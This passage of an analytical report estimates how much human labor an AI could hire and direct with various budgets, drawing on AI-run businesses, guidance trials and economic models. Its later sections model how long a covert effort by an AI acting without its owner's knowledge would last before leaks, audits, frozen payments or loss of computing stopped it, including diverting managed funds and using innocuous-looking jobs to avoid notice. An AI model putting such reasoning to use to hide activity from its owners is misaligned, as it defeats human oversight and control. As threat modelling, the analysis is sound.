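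The missing schedule, the absent bread and the broken payment system wasted labor because they left workers with nothing to do or kept them away from the job. No published record gives the total hours lost. Suppose that each worker lost one day in 20 to scheduling errors and another half hour a day to missing supplies or unanswered questions. Time on task would then be about 0.89. Losing another 10% to lateness would lower the late worker's figure to 0.80, but the other employee may have arrived on time every day.

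The workers also corrected some of the AI's mistakes. The baristas knew what a café is for, so they could tell Mona that eggs were useless there. They could also make coffee and talk to customers without instructions. Luna's post says people were much better at serving customers than expected. A good part of the yield in both businesses therefore came from the workers' judgment, and an AI would get less of this help from people who didn't know the purpose of their work.

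Some evidence supports Lee's doubt that people would put up with an AI boss. Ynet reports that workers called the experience "nauseating" and "disgusting". These workers had a human employer, guaranteed pay and legal protection, and people without them might be less patient. But Mona and Luna both hired people, and the café passed a Swedish labor inspection, as Fortune reports.

The same company started both of these small businesses, and there was no similar human-run shop to compare them with. They support a yield somewhat below 1 for simple work that people already know how to do. They are much weaker evidence about construction or repairs, where the AI would need to notice bad work as well as an empty shop.

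### Trials of AI guidance

A randomized trial can show how much an AI's advice adds to what people would achieve without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. While they worked, 77 randomly chosen participants could consult AI models, and the other 76 had to rely on the internet.

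Only four people with AI help (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the central sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was on a task that 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group completed.

When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. People with AI help also tended to get further through tasks they didn't finish.

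The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may well do better. Participants also decided when to ask for help, so the trial tested advice on request. This is a weaker form of help than directing, because an AI that could see the bench could interrupt someone who was about to make a mistake.

Even a large benefit in this trial wouldn't imply a high yield, because the trial compared two groups of novices, while the yield compares the AI's workers with people who know the job. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trained technician succeeds in 90% of attempts at a task, and a novice succeeds in 35% alone and 49% with AI help. The help makes the novice 1.4 times as successful as before, but still only 0.54 times as successful as the technician. If the novice also takes twice as long per attempt, the yield is 0.27.

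An AI can avoid this loss by hiring the technician, but it then pays a skilled wage and may have to wait for someone to become available, so the choice affects c and S as well as y. Hiring novices saves money only if their wage is lower than the technician's by a larger proportion than their yield is. At a yield of 0.27, a novice paid $50 an hour costs as much per useful hour as a technician paid $185.

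Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) found a larger effect with far fewer people. Eight Anthropic employees without robotics expertise formed two teams of four, and each team tried to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

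Halving the time would double the speed term in the yield. But the comparison had only one team on each side, so a single person who was good with hardware could account for much of the difference. Much of the work was also connecting computers to the robot's sensors and writing programs to control it, where one would expect a language model to help most. The result is some evidence that AI help can double the speed of technical setup work, but almost no evidence about its effect on lifting, carrying or laying bricks.

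### The tenfold estimate, and how much of it one buyer could get

Davidson and Hadshar, in a note published by the research organization Forethought, are much more optimistic than these experiments alone would justify. They estimate a tenfold increase in physical output, rounded down from 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, assuming an economy in which AI supplies plentiful planning and expertise to human workers.

The estimate is for a whole economy, so a single buyer of labor can't simply use 10 as its yield. The factor of 2 for more productive workers still applies. If an earpiece and a camera let someone work twice as fast or make half as many mistakes, a buyer that provides them benefits in every hour it directs.

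The factor of 3 for better-run organizations applies only when the AI runs the organization. An AI that starts its own company can choose the layout of the workshop, the order of the jobs and the stock of spare parts, but one that hires a plumbing firm has to work with the owner's habits and the existing van. Even an AI with its own company depends on suppliers and inspectors it doesn't manage, whereas in Davidson and Hadshar's economy the suppliers and inspectors would have improved too.

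The factor of 2 for manual workers doesn't belong in the yield. It describes people moving into physical jobs after AI takes over office work, which wouldn't make anyone produce more in an hour. For one buyer, this would mean more applicants, which would raise S, and perhaps lower wages, which would lower c.

That leaves at most 2 × 3 = 6 for an AI that runs its own company, and at most 2 for one that guides individual workers on separate jobs. Both figures assume an AI that is much better at management than ordinary managers. Luna and Mona were worse than ordinary managers, so their factor for organizations would have been less than 1.

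Some of the factor of 3 could also come from better equipment. If an AI replaces hand saws with a cutting machine, each worker produces more. An estimate that includes this gain in the yield should also subtract the machine's price from the money left for labor.

### Why more intelligence may add less and less

Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu, of the University of Pennsylvania, give a reason to doubt the higher of these numbers. Their Brookings paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (November 2025) divides the economy into a physical part, which acts on the world, and an intelligence part, which determines how well the physical part acts. If the two are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other, then adding intelligence to a fixed amount of physical input brings smaller and smaller gains, which they call intelligence saturation.

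Good instructions can keep a bricklayer from building crooked walls, making wasted trips or waiting hours for mortar. But the bricklayer still has to pick up each brick and set it down, and better instructions hardly speed that up.

The model uses a standard formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution function. In simple form, it is:

Y = [a × P^r + (1 − a) × I^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, P is the physical input, I is the intelligence applied to it, and a is the weight on the physical part. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. When r is below zero, the inputs are complements, and adding intelligence cannot raise output above a certain ceiling.

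For example, if the two inputs have equal weight (a = 0.5) and r is −1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2PI/(P + I). If P stays at 1 and ordinary management counts as I = 1, output under ordinary management is 1, so Y can be read as the yield.

| Intelligence (I) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |

Doubling intelligence from 1 to 2 adds 33% to output. Raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 9%, and output never reaches 2. The formula also covers bad management. An AI that supplies half the usual intelligence gets two-thirds of the usual output.

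The ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions. With equal weights, changing r from −1 to about −0.39 raises it from 2 to 6, the most that Davidson and Hadshar's factors would give a single buyer. If r is above zero, intelligence can replace physical input and there is no ceiling. The two papers are therefore compatible for some values of r, and the practical disagreement is over how much of a physical job better thinking can remove. The trials described above are too small to measure this.

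The answer also varies with the job. Diagnosing a fault in a boiler may take two hours of searching and five minutes of repair, so an AI that knows where to look could save most of the time. It could save much less of the time spent carrying 200 boxes up the stairs. Using a single value of r for all physical work is a simplification that suits a model of the economy better than an estimate for one project.

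The saturation argument assumes that the physical input is fixed, but a clever manager could change the design so that the building needs fewer bricks, or find that the project doesn't need a building. The simple formula leaves out this way of getting more from each hour. However, the gain comes only once per design, and the new design still needs people to carry it out.

### Low, middle and high yields

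The three estimates below combine the experiments with some judgment.

| Estimate | Time on task | Work that stands | Speed | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.7 |
| High | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The low yield applies when inexperienced people do skilled work, or when the AI can't tell whether they did it properly. In these cases half of the work fails, as one might expect from the laboratory trial, and workers often lack instructions or parts.

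The middle yield is for people who already know how to do the work, directed by an AI that plans reasonably well but sometimes forgets things. The time on task falls within the range suggested by the assumed losses at Andon Market. The allowance for failed work is a guess, because neither the shop nor the café produced anything that could fail the way a repair can. Luna and Mona ran on older models, so 0.7 may be too low for the best current ones. It could also be too high, because both agents had a company fixing their tools, and Luna still needed a reminder of its own rules.

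The high yield of 2 requires an AI that wastes no more time or materials than a good manager and makes every worker twice as fast. It matches Davidson and Hadshar's factor for more productive workers, the speed difference in Project Fetch and the ceiling in the saturation example. These aren't three independent confirmations, because the first is a rough judgment, the second comes from comparing two teams and the third follows from the chosen value of r. A yield of 6 can't be ruled out for an AI-run company, but no experiment so far has come near it.

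Very simple errands should have a higher yield than the middle estimate, perhaps 0.9, because they need little explanation and failure is obvious. Work by an established firm should have a yield close to 1 if the AI asks for the right job, since the firm's own foreman manages the crew.

Dividing c by y gives the price of a useful hour. At $50 per paid hour, a useful hour costs $250 with the low yield, about $71 with the middle one and $25 with the high one. The AI can therefore lose as much by managing badly as it could save by moving the work to a much cheaper country. The high yield is less certain than the low one, because many ordinary businesses waste most of a paid hour, while there is no record of an AI doubling a workforce's output.

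## How soon a covert effort would be exposed or stopped

The total work an AI gets depends on how long the effort lasts. An open effort can continue until the money runs out, but a covert one ends when somebody able to stop it finds out, which could take anywhere from a few hours to many years.

### The leak model

Suppose N people work full-time on a covert effort, and each has a leak rate of p per year. If they leak independently of each other, the chance that nobody has leaked after t years is e^(−pNt), and the average time to the first leak is 1/(pN) years. N people do N worker-years of work per year, so the average amount of work before the first leak is:

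N × 1/(pN) = 1/p worker-years

Hiring ten times as many people gets the work done ten times as fast, but the first leak also comes ten times as soon, so the average amount of labor the AI gets before a leak is the same however many people it hires. If p, the chance that a given worker leaks in a given year, is 1%, that average is 100 worker-years. If p is 0.1%, it is 1,000.

| Participants | Average time to first leak, p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
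|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | 100 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 9 hours | 4 days |

With a leak rate of 1% per worker per year, a covert effort would use an average of 100 worker-years of labor before somebody talked. At $50 an hour, that labor would cost $10 million, out of the largest reference budget of $10 billion.

How long a single effort goes without a leak depends heavily on luck. At the same leak rate, half of all efforts would have a leak before reaching 69 worker-years and one in ten before reaching 11, while one in ten would pass 230 without one.

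An effort may also finish before anyone talks. If it is planned to last T years, the expected labor is (1 − e^(−pNT))/p worker-years. At a leak rate of 1%, 100 people working for one year would complete an average of 63 of their planned 100 worker-years, and 1,000 people would complete 100 of their 1,000. At 0.1%, those averages rise to 95 and 632. Ten people would complete at least 9.5 of their ten worker-years on average at either rate, so leaks are a minor problem for small, short jobs.

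The model assumes full-time workers who stay to the end. Gig workers who do ten hours a week can leak as easily as anyone else but supply only a quarter of a worker-year each, which cuts the average labor before the first leak from 100 worker-years to 25. Former workers can leak too. If the whole workforce changes every year and the leak rate is 1%, an effort with 100 workers averages 66 worker-years before the first leak. An effort with ten workers averages only 31, because it lasts longer and builds up more former workers for each current one.

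A leak stops the effort only if somebody believes it and acts on it. If each leak has a chance q of doing so, the expected labor rises to 1/(pq). When one leak in five is effective, the expected labor is 500 worker-years at a leak rate of 1% and 5,000 at a rate of 0.1%. This formula treats leaks as independent, but several reports of the same thing are more convincing than one. If it always took five reports to get a response, the expected labor at a leak rate of 1% would still be 500 worker-years, but the effort would seldom end very early.

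### Leak rates from three exposed secrets

The best-known attempt to estimate p is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, PLOS ONE, 2016). Grimes took leak rates from three real secrets that insiders at American government agencies had exposed, and used them to assess whether a huge scientific hoax, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed PRISM, part of the agency's mass surveillance of internet users. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin long after doctors knew it cured the disease. In the 1990s Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic tests at the FBI that had helped convict innocent people.

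| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Leak rate per year | 1/p, in worker-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% | 244,000 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% | 238,000 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% | 4,100 |

At the lowest of these rates, 100,000 people could work for more than two years before the first leak, so exposure would hardly limit even the largest reference budget. But Grimes meant the rates as lower bounds and chose assumptions that favored the conspirators. He counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. He also used a recent count of all Public Health Service officers (6,700) and the size of the FBI's modern forensic staff (500).

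The leak rate depends heavily on who is counted as knowing the secret. The FBI had 28 dedicated hair analysts, and a later review found that at least 26 of them had given misleading testimony. If only those 28 had known the secret, the same calculation would give a leak rate of 0.44%, or one leak per 230 worker-years or so, instead of one per 4,100. Whitehurst's complaints covered more than hair analysis, so 28 is probably too few, but the true rate could easily be ten times the one in the table.

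Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes could sample only secrets that came out, which biases the estimated leak rate in the opposite direction. If nine similar secrets had stayed hidden for every one exposed, the average rate would be a tenth as high or less. Hagen also objects that the three cases are too different to support a general rate. For example, the Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, while Snowden took great personal risks to reveal secret programs.

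The paper also contained a mathematical error. Grimes used a formula for a constant rate of leaks even where the number of conspirators shrank as they died, so the calculated chance that a secret had already come out could fall over time. A reader, nmrqip (2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula. The original paper stated that a one-time secret shared by about 650 people would have more than a 5% chance of exposure. The corrected number is 1,328 people, for exposure within ten years. The main results, which assumed a constant number of conspirators, did not change.

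In the same discussion on the journal's website, Martin Robbins and Richard Tol argued that three cases were too few to support any conclusion. Robbins noted that one rate was more than 50 times the other two. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

The correction left another problem. Grimes calculates the chance of at least one leak within a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and uses it as the expected number of leaks per year. The two are nearly equal for small groups, but a very large group could produce several leaks a year, and a probability can't exceed 1. Under this formula, even the largest group would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. For a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people, Grimes calculates that reaching that chance would take 3.7 years, but using pN as the rate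 gives 1.8 years.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies the same formula week by week, which reduces the minimum from three years to three weeks. An imaginary plot by 887,000 drug-company employees reaches a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks, whereas a plot by 714,000 took 3.2 years in the 2016 paper. Nearly all the difference comes from the change of units. The 1/p model avoids this problem because it uses pN directly.

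These cases also give some evidence about q. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to superiors between 1992 and 1997, and the FBI took no notice. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, years before it became a scandal. Hagen also cites Lloyd Jowers, who confessed to a small role in the assassination of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A jury in a civil case accepted this, but the government dismissed it and the press paid little attention. Confessions can be false, which is one reason q is less than 1.

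But the FBI and the Public Health Service had their own reputations to protect. The AI's owner, a bank or the police would usually have no reason to hide a covert AI effort that someone reported to them, so q could be much higher.

### Strangers hired online

Government employees who share a secret know what they are hiding, and most have strong reasons to keep quiet. They may believe in the purpose, fear prosecution or want to keep their careers. Some secret projects, such as the Manhattan Project, have had very large staffs.

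People hired online for a few hours have no such reasons to keep quiet. They owe the customer no loyalty and lose nothing by talking, and being hired by an AI is a good story. The employees of Andon Labs' businesses complained to journalists about their AI bosses, and the TaskRabbit worker asked about robots within minutes.

On the other hand, most strangers hired for a task have little to tell. Somebody paid to carry a box across town knows only about the box and the two addresses. Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers on RentAHuman could not reliably tell whether their employer was a person or a program. Hagen makes a similar point about ordinary conspiracies, quoting the philosopher M Dentith's argument that people can take part in one without realizing it.

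The leak rate for strangers is therefore the share of workers who come across something revealing multiplied by the yearly chance that such a person reports or publishes it. If 2% of workers come across something revealing and half of those talk within a year, the leak rate is about 1% a year. If only 0.2% come across something revealing, it is about 0.1%. Among committed insiders, that share may be close to 100%, so secrecy depends on keeping the yearly chance that each one talks very small.

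No one has directly measured the leak rate or the share of workers who notice something for strangers hired online. Leak rates of 0.1% and 1% are reasonable values for an estimate. The 0.44% rate from the FBI's hair analysts falls between them, but it describes insiders who knew the secret. The share of workers who notice something also depends heavily on the project. Fifty people who each deliver one parcel see much less than 50 people who spend a year in the same workshop, where they can compare what they have been told.

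The assumption that leaks are independent is also doubtful. Late pay would annoy all the workers at once, and a news report about one worker's strange job could lead hundreds of others to question their own. Leaks would therefore come in clusters. For a given leak rate, clustering makes the first leak come later on average, but the effort is less likely to survive that leak because other workers' reports would corroborate it.

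### Screening, frozen payments and lost computing

A covert effort can also end even if none of its workers expose it. A marketplace can refuse its jobs, a bank can freeze its money, the police can close its premises, and whoever controls the AI's computers can switch it off.

Mehta and Deshkumar tested how well simple screening worked on the 303 RentAHuman listings they had collected. Two researchers first decided independently which listings were abusive, for example because they asked workers to create fraudulent accounts or impersonate someone. The researchers then wrote seven rules based on certain words and suspicious combinations of price and number of places. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), of which 51 were abusive. The marketplace had no such screening at the time.

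This test favors the rules, because the researchers wrote them after labeling the same listings they tested them on. They call the rules a minimum baseline, and new listings would be a fairer test. The number of abusive listings is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by type of abuse adds up to only 35.

Even perfect screening of this kind would mostly catch jobs that are suspicious in themselves. The seven rules flagged only one of the roughly 250 listings that weren't abusive. If an AI acting without its owner's permission hired someone to assemble shelves, the listing would look like any other request for shelf assembly. Screening therefore limits the kind of work an AI can commission on a marketplace much more than the amount.

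When a marketplace, building firm or worker refuses, the AI usually loses some time and one source of labor. This lowers the supply ceiling, but the rest of the effort continues unless whoever refused also reports it.

Frozen payments are more serious, since strangers stop working when the pay stops. RentAHuman holds customers' payments in escrow, where the money stays with a third party until the job is done. JURIST adds that the payments go through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so several companies could stop them. These companies often block more than the law requires. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary tried to sign up from Iran and found that paid tasks were unavailable there, although the site cited no specific law.

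The police can stop an effort by closing a workshop or seizing its equipment, without convicting anyone. A conviction could be hard to get, according to JURIST, because an AI has no legal identity, a worker may not have known the purpose of the job, and the person who set up the AI may not have foreseen what it would do. Closing a marketplace has a less lasting effect. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research showing that anonymous online markets kept reappearing after police takedowns because the demand was still there.

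If the AI lost its computing, it could no longer direct any work. An AI that runs on its owner's computers depends on the owner not noticing the effort, and one that rents computing depends on the provider and on the account that pays the bill. Workers might finish the day's tasks, and a contractor with its own foreman might finish the job, but the AI could not send new instructions or payments.

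Most of these risks exist even if the AI hires few people, so the model needs another term for them. Let h be the rate per year at which something other than a worker's leak ends the effort. The expected labor is then N/(h + pqN). In the table, h and q are both 1, which means that such an event happens once a year on average and that every leak is effective.

| Participants | Expected worker-years, p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
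|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 990 |

The size of the workforce now matters. With ten people, the main danger is frozen accounts and lost computing, so a lower leak rate hardly helps. With 100,000 people, leaks are the main danger, and the result is again close to 1/p. There is little evidence about h, and the figure of once a year is only an illustration. The rate would probably rise with the amount of money involved, because large payments get more attention.

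### What the law requires when software hires people

Employment law affects how long a covert effort lasts because it makes particular people responsible for what the software does. For example, California's governor signed four laws on AI at work on September 30, 2026. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), one of them, SB 947, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a human confirm the decision using relevant supporting information. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* describes the bill as the first of its kind in the United States.

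*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an analysis by the law firm CDF Labor Law from before the signing, gives the details. The law applies from July 1, 2027, to public and private employers of any size. Workers dismissed this way must get a written notice that explains the software's role and names a human they can contact. They can also ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. A violation can cost $500, which is trivial for a large employer, but the state can also order the worker's reinstatement. Humans at Andon Labs were already doing something similar when they reviewed Luna's recommendation to fire the late worker.

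Two of the other California laws restrict AI systems that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, and generally prohibit surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. An AI that used cameras to direct employees would have to take both laws into account. The fourth law requires employers to report the role of AI in certain mass layoffs.

Colorado's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, also cover hiring. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules presume that software influenced a hiring decision if it scored or ranked the applicant and the employer looked at the result before deciding. An employer who disputes this needs evidence that the person who decided considered other information, had enough time and was free to overrule the software.

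In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says that employers who use hiring software are still responsible for the outcome, even though courts are allowing claims against the companies that sell it to proceed.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, about 43 million in the EU according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Where a platform directs and controls the work, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). Platforms must also inform workers about automated systems, offer human review of important decisions and declare the work in the country where it takes place (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to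 redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

Only four member states met the December 2, 2026, deadline to put the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Most European gig workers therefore don't have these protections yet.

Outside the directive, courts disagree about who counts as an employee. JURIST reports that the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers are workers entitled to the minimum wage, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The more exactly software specifies a job, the stronger the argument that the worker is an employee. Continuous guidance through an earpiece would make a strong case, but if nobody had authorized the AI to hire, it would be unclear who the employer was.

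None of these laws forbids an AI to commission work. An open effort can comply by hiring a person to review dismissals and answer complaints, though this adds costs and paperwork. In a covert effort, each legal duty gives somebody a reason to look at the records and ask who is in charge. But the duties fall on employers and platforms, so an AI that buys deliveries or repairs as an ordinary customer would encounter few of them.

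### Work that needs little secrecy

The leak model overestimates the danger when the work is legal and has a plausible purpose. A carpenter who builds shelves for an online shop can tell everyone about the job without exposing anything, even if he knows that an AI runs the shop. RentAHuman advertises that AI agents hire people, and Andon Market stayed open through months of newspaper coverage. In such cases q is close to zero, because nobody has a reason to act on what the worker reveals.

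An effort is still covert if the AI's owner doesn't know about the shop. The owner is most likely to find out through the accounts, and that risk belongs in h. In the earlier example, an AI manages $10 billion a year for an institution and diverts 1% of it. That gives it $100 million a year, enough to pay 1,000 workers $50 an hour. If the workers have nothing revealing to say and auditors have a 50% chance of finding the diversion in any year, the effort lasts an average of 1.4 years and gets about 1,400 worker-years of labor. That is 14 times what the simple model allows at a leak rate of 1%.

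Hagen also argues that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, since many need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. An AI that wanted a finished building or a shipment of equipment might lose little if the truth came out afterwards, although the owner or the police could still seize the building or equipment.

A plausible purpose is harder to maintain as the effort grows. Ten carpenters can pass as the staff of a shop, but 10,000 would interest tax authorities, competitors and journalists even if every job were legal. Some work has no innocent explanation at any size, and some needs licenses and inspections that bring in outsiders who know what to look for.

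If an AI's owners trust it and know what it is doing, workers have no secret to reveal. The leak model doesn't apply, and the AI can keep commissioning work until the owners change their minds, the money runs out or a government intervenes. The AI is less protected if its owners trust it but don't know what it is doing. Owners who approve a large budget without asking how it is spent may leave the AI alone for years, but a single careful audit could end the effort.

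## Combining the figures: three worked estimates

The table applies the formula min(B/c, S, D) × y to the three reference cases, using the estimates from the earlier sections. It assumes separate, simple jobs, such as deliveries, inspections and small repairs, at American prices, so nearly all of the money can go to labor. These results and those below are this report's own calculations, and several inputs are assumptions.

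| Step | $100,000, once | $100 million a year | $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-in cost of an hour (c) | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Paid hours the budget buys (B/c) | 2,000 | 2 million | 200 million |
| Supply ceiling (S) | 50,000 | 8 million | 8 million |
| Direction capacity (D) | 100,000 | 200 million | 200 million |
| Binding limit | Money | Money | Supply |
| Paid hours obtained | 2,000 | 2 million | 8 million |
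| Yield (y) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Useful hours | 1,400 | 1.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Useful worker-years | 0.7 | 700 | 2,800 |

The smallest budget buys about eight months of useful work from one person. The supply figure for this estimate comes from one small marketplace in one city, and the direction figure comes from one ordinary account with a model provider. Both figures are so far above 2,000 hours that raising them would not change the estimate.

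The middle budget buys 700 useful worker-years a year, somewhat less than the thousand people in the debate between Cotra and Lee. The largest budget is a hundred times bigger but buys only four times as much work, because the AI runs out of workers after spending $400 million, or 4% of the money.

A project that also needs premises and machines can buy less labor. If these leave only a quarter of the budget for labor, as in the workshop example, the first two results fall to about 0.18 and 175 useful worker-years. The third stays at 2,800, because $2.5 billion would still buy far more hours than the market could supply.

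### Three ways to use $10 billion a year

The result for the largest budget depends mostly on how the AI organizes the work.

| Arrangement | Money buys | Supply | Direction | Useful worker-years | Spent on labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint project, $50 an hour | 200 million hours | 8 million | 2 million | 700 | $100 million |
| Separate jobs through apps and local firms, $50 an hour | 200 million hours | 8 million | 200 million | 2,800 | $400 million |
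| Large employer in Mexico after three years, $5 an hour | 2 billion hours | 200 million | 200 million | 70,000 | $1 billion |

On a single joint project, the AI can direct at most about 1,000 people, so it gets no more work than it would with $100 million. Even this assumes enough workers would move to the site.

The Mexican employer gets 100 times as much, and human site managers do most of the directing. The employer would still have $9 billion for materials or hiring in other countries, so 70,000 is not an upper limit. But reaching 70,000 depends on three years of open hiring at a wage that would probably rise.

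### Why multiplying the extremes exaggerates the range

Combining all the unfavorable values, and then all the favorable ones, gives a range for the $100 million estimate that is too wide to be useful. At $150 an hour, with a supply of 50,000 hours and a yield of 0.2, the AI gets 5 useful worker-years. At $5 an hour, with a supply of 200 million hours and a yield of 2, it gets 20,000, which is 4,000 times as many.

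Part of this spread comes from combining different kinds of labor and hiring, rather than from uncertainty. The $5 is the price of a construction helper in Mexico and the $150 that of an American electrician, and anyone estimating a particular project can find out which one it needs. The supply figures also describe different ways of hiring, so it makes sense to choose the arrangement first and then consider how wrong each figure could be within it.

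The rest of the exaggeration comes from assuming that every input is at its extreme at once. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) analyzes this problem for risk estimates that multiply several cautious inputs. Suppose an estimator gives each of two independent, equally uncertain factors a value that the true figure has a 5% chance of exceeding. On the usual assumption about the shape of the errors, described below, the true product has about a 1% chance of exceeding the product of those values. With three factors, the chance is about 0.2%. The Nuclear Institute's *appropriate conservatism in safety cases* warns engineers that combining cautious values can easily give a wildly unrealistic answer.

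### Combining two factors by hand

The remedy is to work with logarithms. As *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021) explains, when independent factors multiply, their logarithms add, and so do the variances of those logarithms. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, so the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. With many factors, the logarithm of the product approaches a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the product is then called lognormal.

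Suppose two independent factors could each be three times too high or too low.

1. The logarithm of 3 (base 10) is 0.477.
2. Its square is 0.228, and two of these add up to 0.455.
3. The square root of 0.455 is 0.675.
4. Ten to the power 0.675 is 4.7.

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 4.7 either way, compared with 9 if both errors had to point in the same direction. An estimate of 700 worker-years would range from about 150 to 3,300, instead of from 78 to 6,300. If each factor has a 90% chance of being within its range, the narrower range also has a 90% chance of containing the answer, and the wider one has a 98% chance.

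The gap grows with more factors. Grilo (2024), in *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, gives an example with three lognormal factors, each with a high value 100 times its low value. Multiplying the extremes gives a millionfold range, but the correct range is about 2,900-fold. *Frequentist and Bayesian approaches for food allergen risk assessment* uses the same rule to combine three lognormal inputs: how much people eat, how contaminated the food is and what dose causes a reaction.

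The middle of a range on a logarithmic scale is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the low and high values. For the yield, the square root of 0.2 × 2 is 0.63, close to the 0.7 in the table. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* uses the population of Chile to show why splitting a guess into parts can also help. A direct guess of between 1 million and 100 million has a geometric mean of 10 million. Multiplying the geometric means for the number of regions (5 to 30) and the people in each (500,000 to 5 million) gives 19 million, and the actual population is about 18 million. Splitting helps only when the estimator knows more about the parts than about the whole.

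### Ranges for the three results

For simple work at American prices, a reasonable judgment is that the cost of an hour could be wrong by a factor of two and the yield by a factor of three. The supply of 8 million hours could be wrong by a factor of five. Each range is meant to contain the true value about nine times in ten.

| Budget | Middle result | What is uncertain | Combined factor | Range in useful worker-years |
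|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, once | 0.7 | Cost and yield | 3.7 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| $100 million a year | 700 | Cost and yield | 3.7 | 190 to 2,600 |
| $10 billion a year | 2,800 | Supply and yield | 7 | 400 to 20,000 |

The cost of an hour doesn't appear in the last row because the AI has more money than it can use.

The rule for combining spreads works for multiplication, but the formula also takes a minimum. With $100 million, the supply of workers is four times what the money buys. Given the spreads above, supply would be the tighter limit about one time in ten, so the range should extend slightly lower.

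The problem is larger when two limits are equal. For a single joint project, $100 million buys 2 million hours and the AI can direct 2 million. If the first figure is uncertain by a factor of two and the second by a factor of three, the smaller of the two has a median of about 1.5 million hours, which lowers the median result from 700 useful worker-years to roughly 525. For more complicated estimates, a computer can run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each input, applies the formula to each set and sorts the results.

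The errors may also be related. Bad management can both raise the cost of an hour, through extra waiting, and lower the yield. If the two errors always went together, the combined factor for the first two budgets would be 6 instead of 3.7. Hiring novices has the opposite effect because their lower wages partly make up for their lower yield. The factor could then be as small as 1.5.

Multiplying the extremes is useful when nobody knows how the errors are related. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* describes a method called probability bounds analysis, which finds the full range of results that the input ranges allow and gives that range an approximate probability. If two inputs each have a 10% chance of being outside their ranges, their product has at most a 20% chance of being outside the combined range, however the errors are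 related.

Giving only the middle result would be worse than giving too wide a range. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows this with a simplified calculation of whether the galaxy contains other civilizations. It multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting all nine to the best guess of 0.1 gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of having a civilization. With 100 billion stars, a galaxy with no other civilizations would then be practically impossible. But drawing the factors at random leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time, because a few very low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

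The labor estimate has fewer factors and narrower ranges, so the effect is milder. With an estimate of 700 useful worker-years and a combined factor of 3.7, a project that needs 300 would still fall short about one time in seven.

### Open and covert work at the same budget

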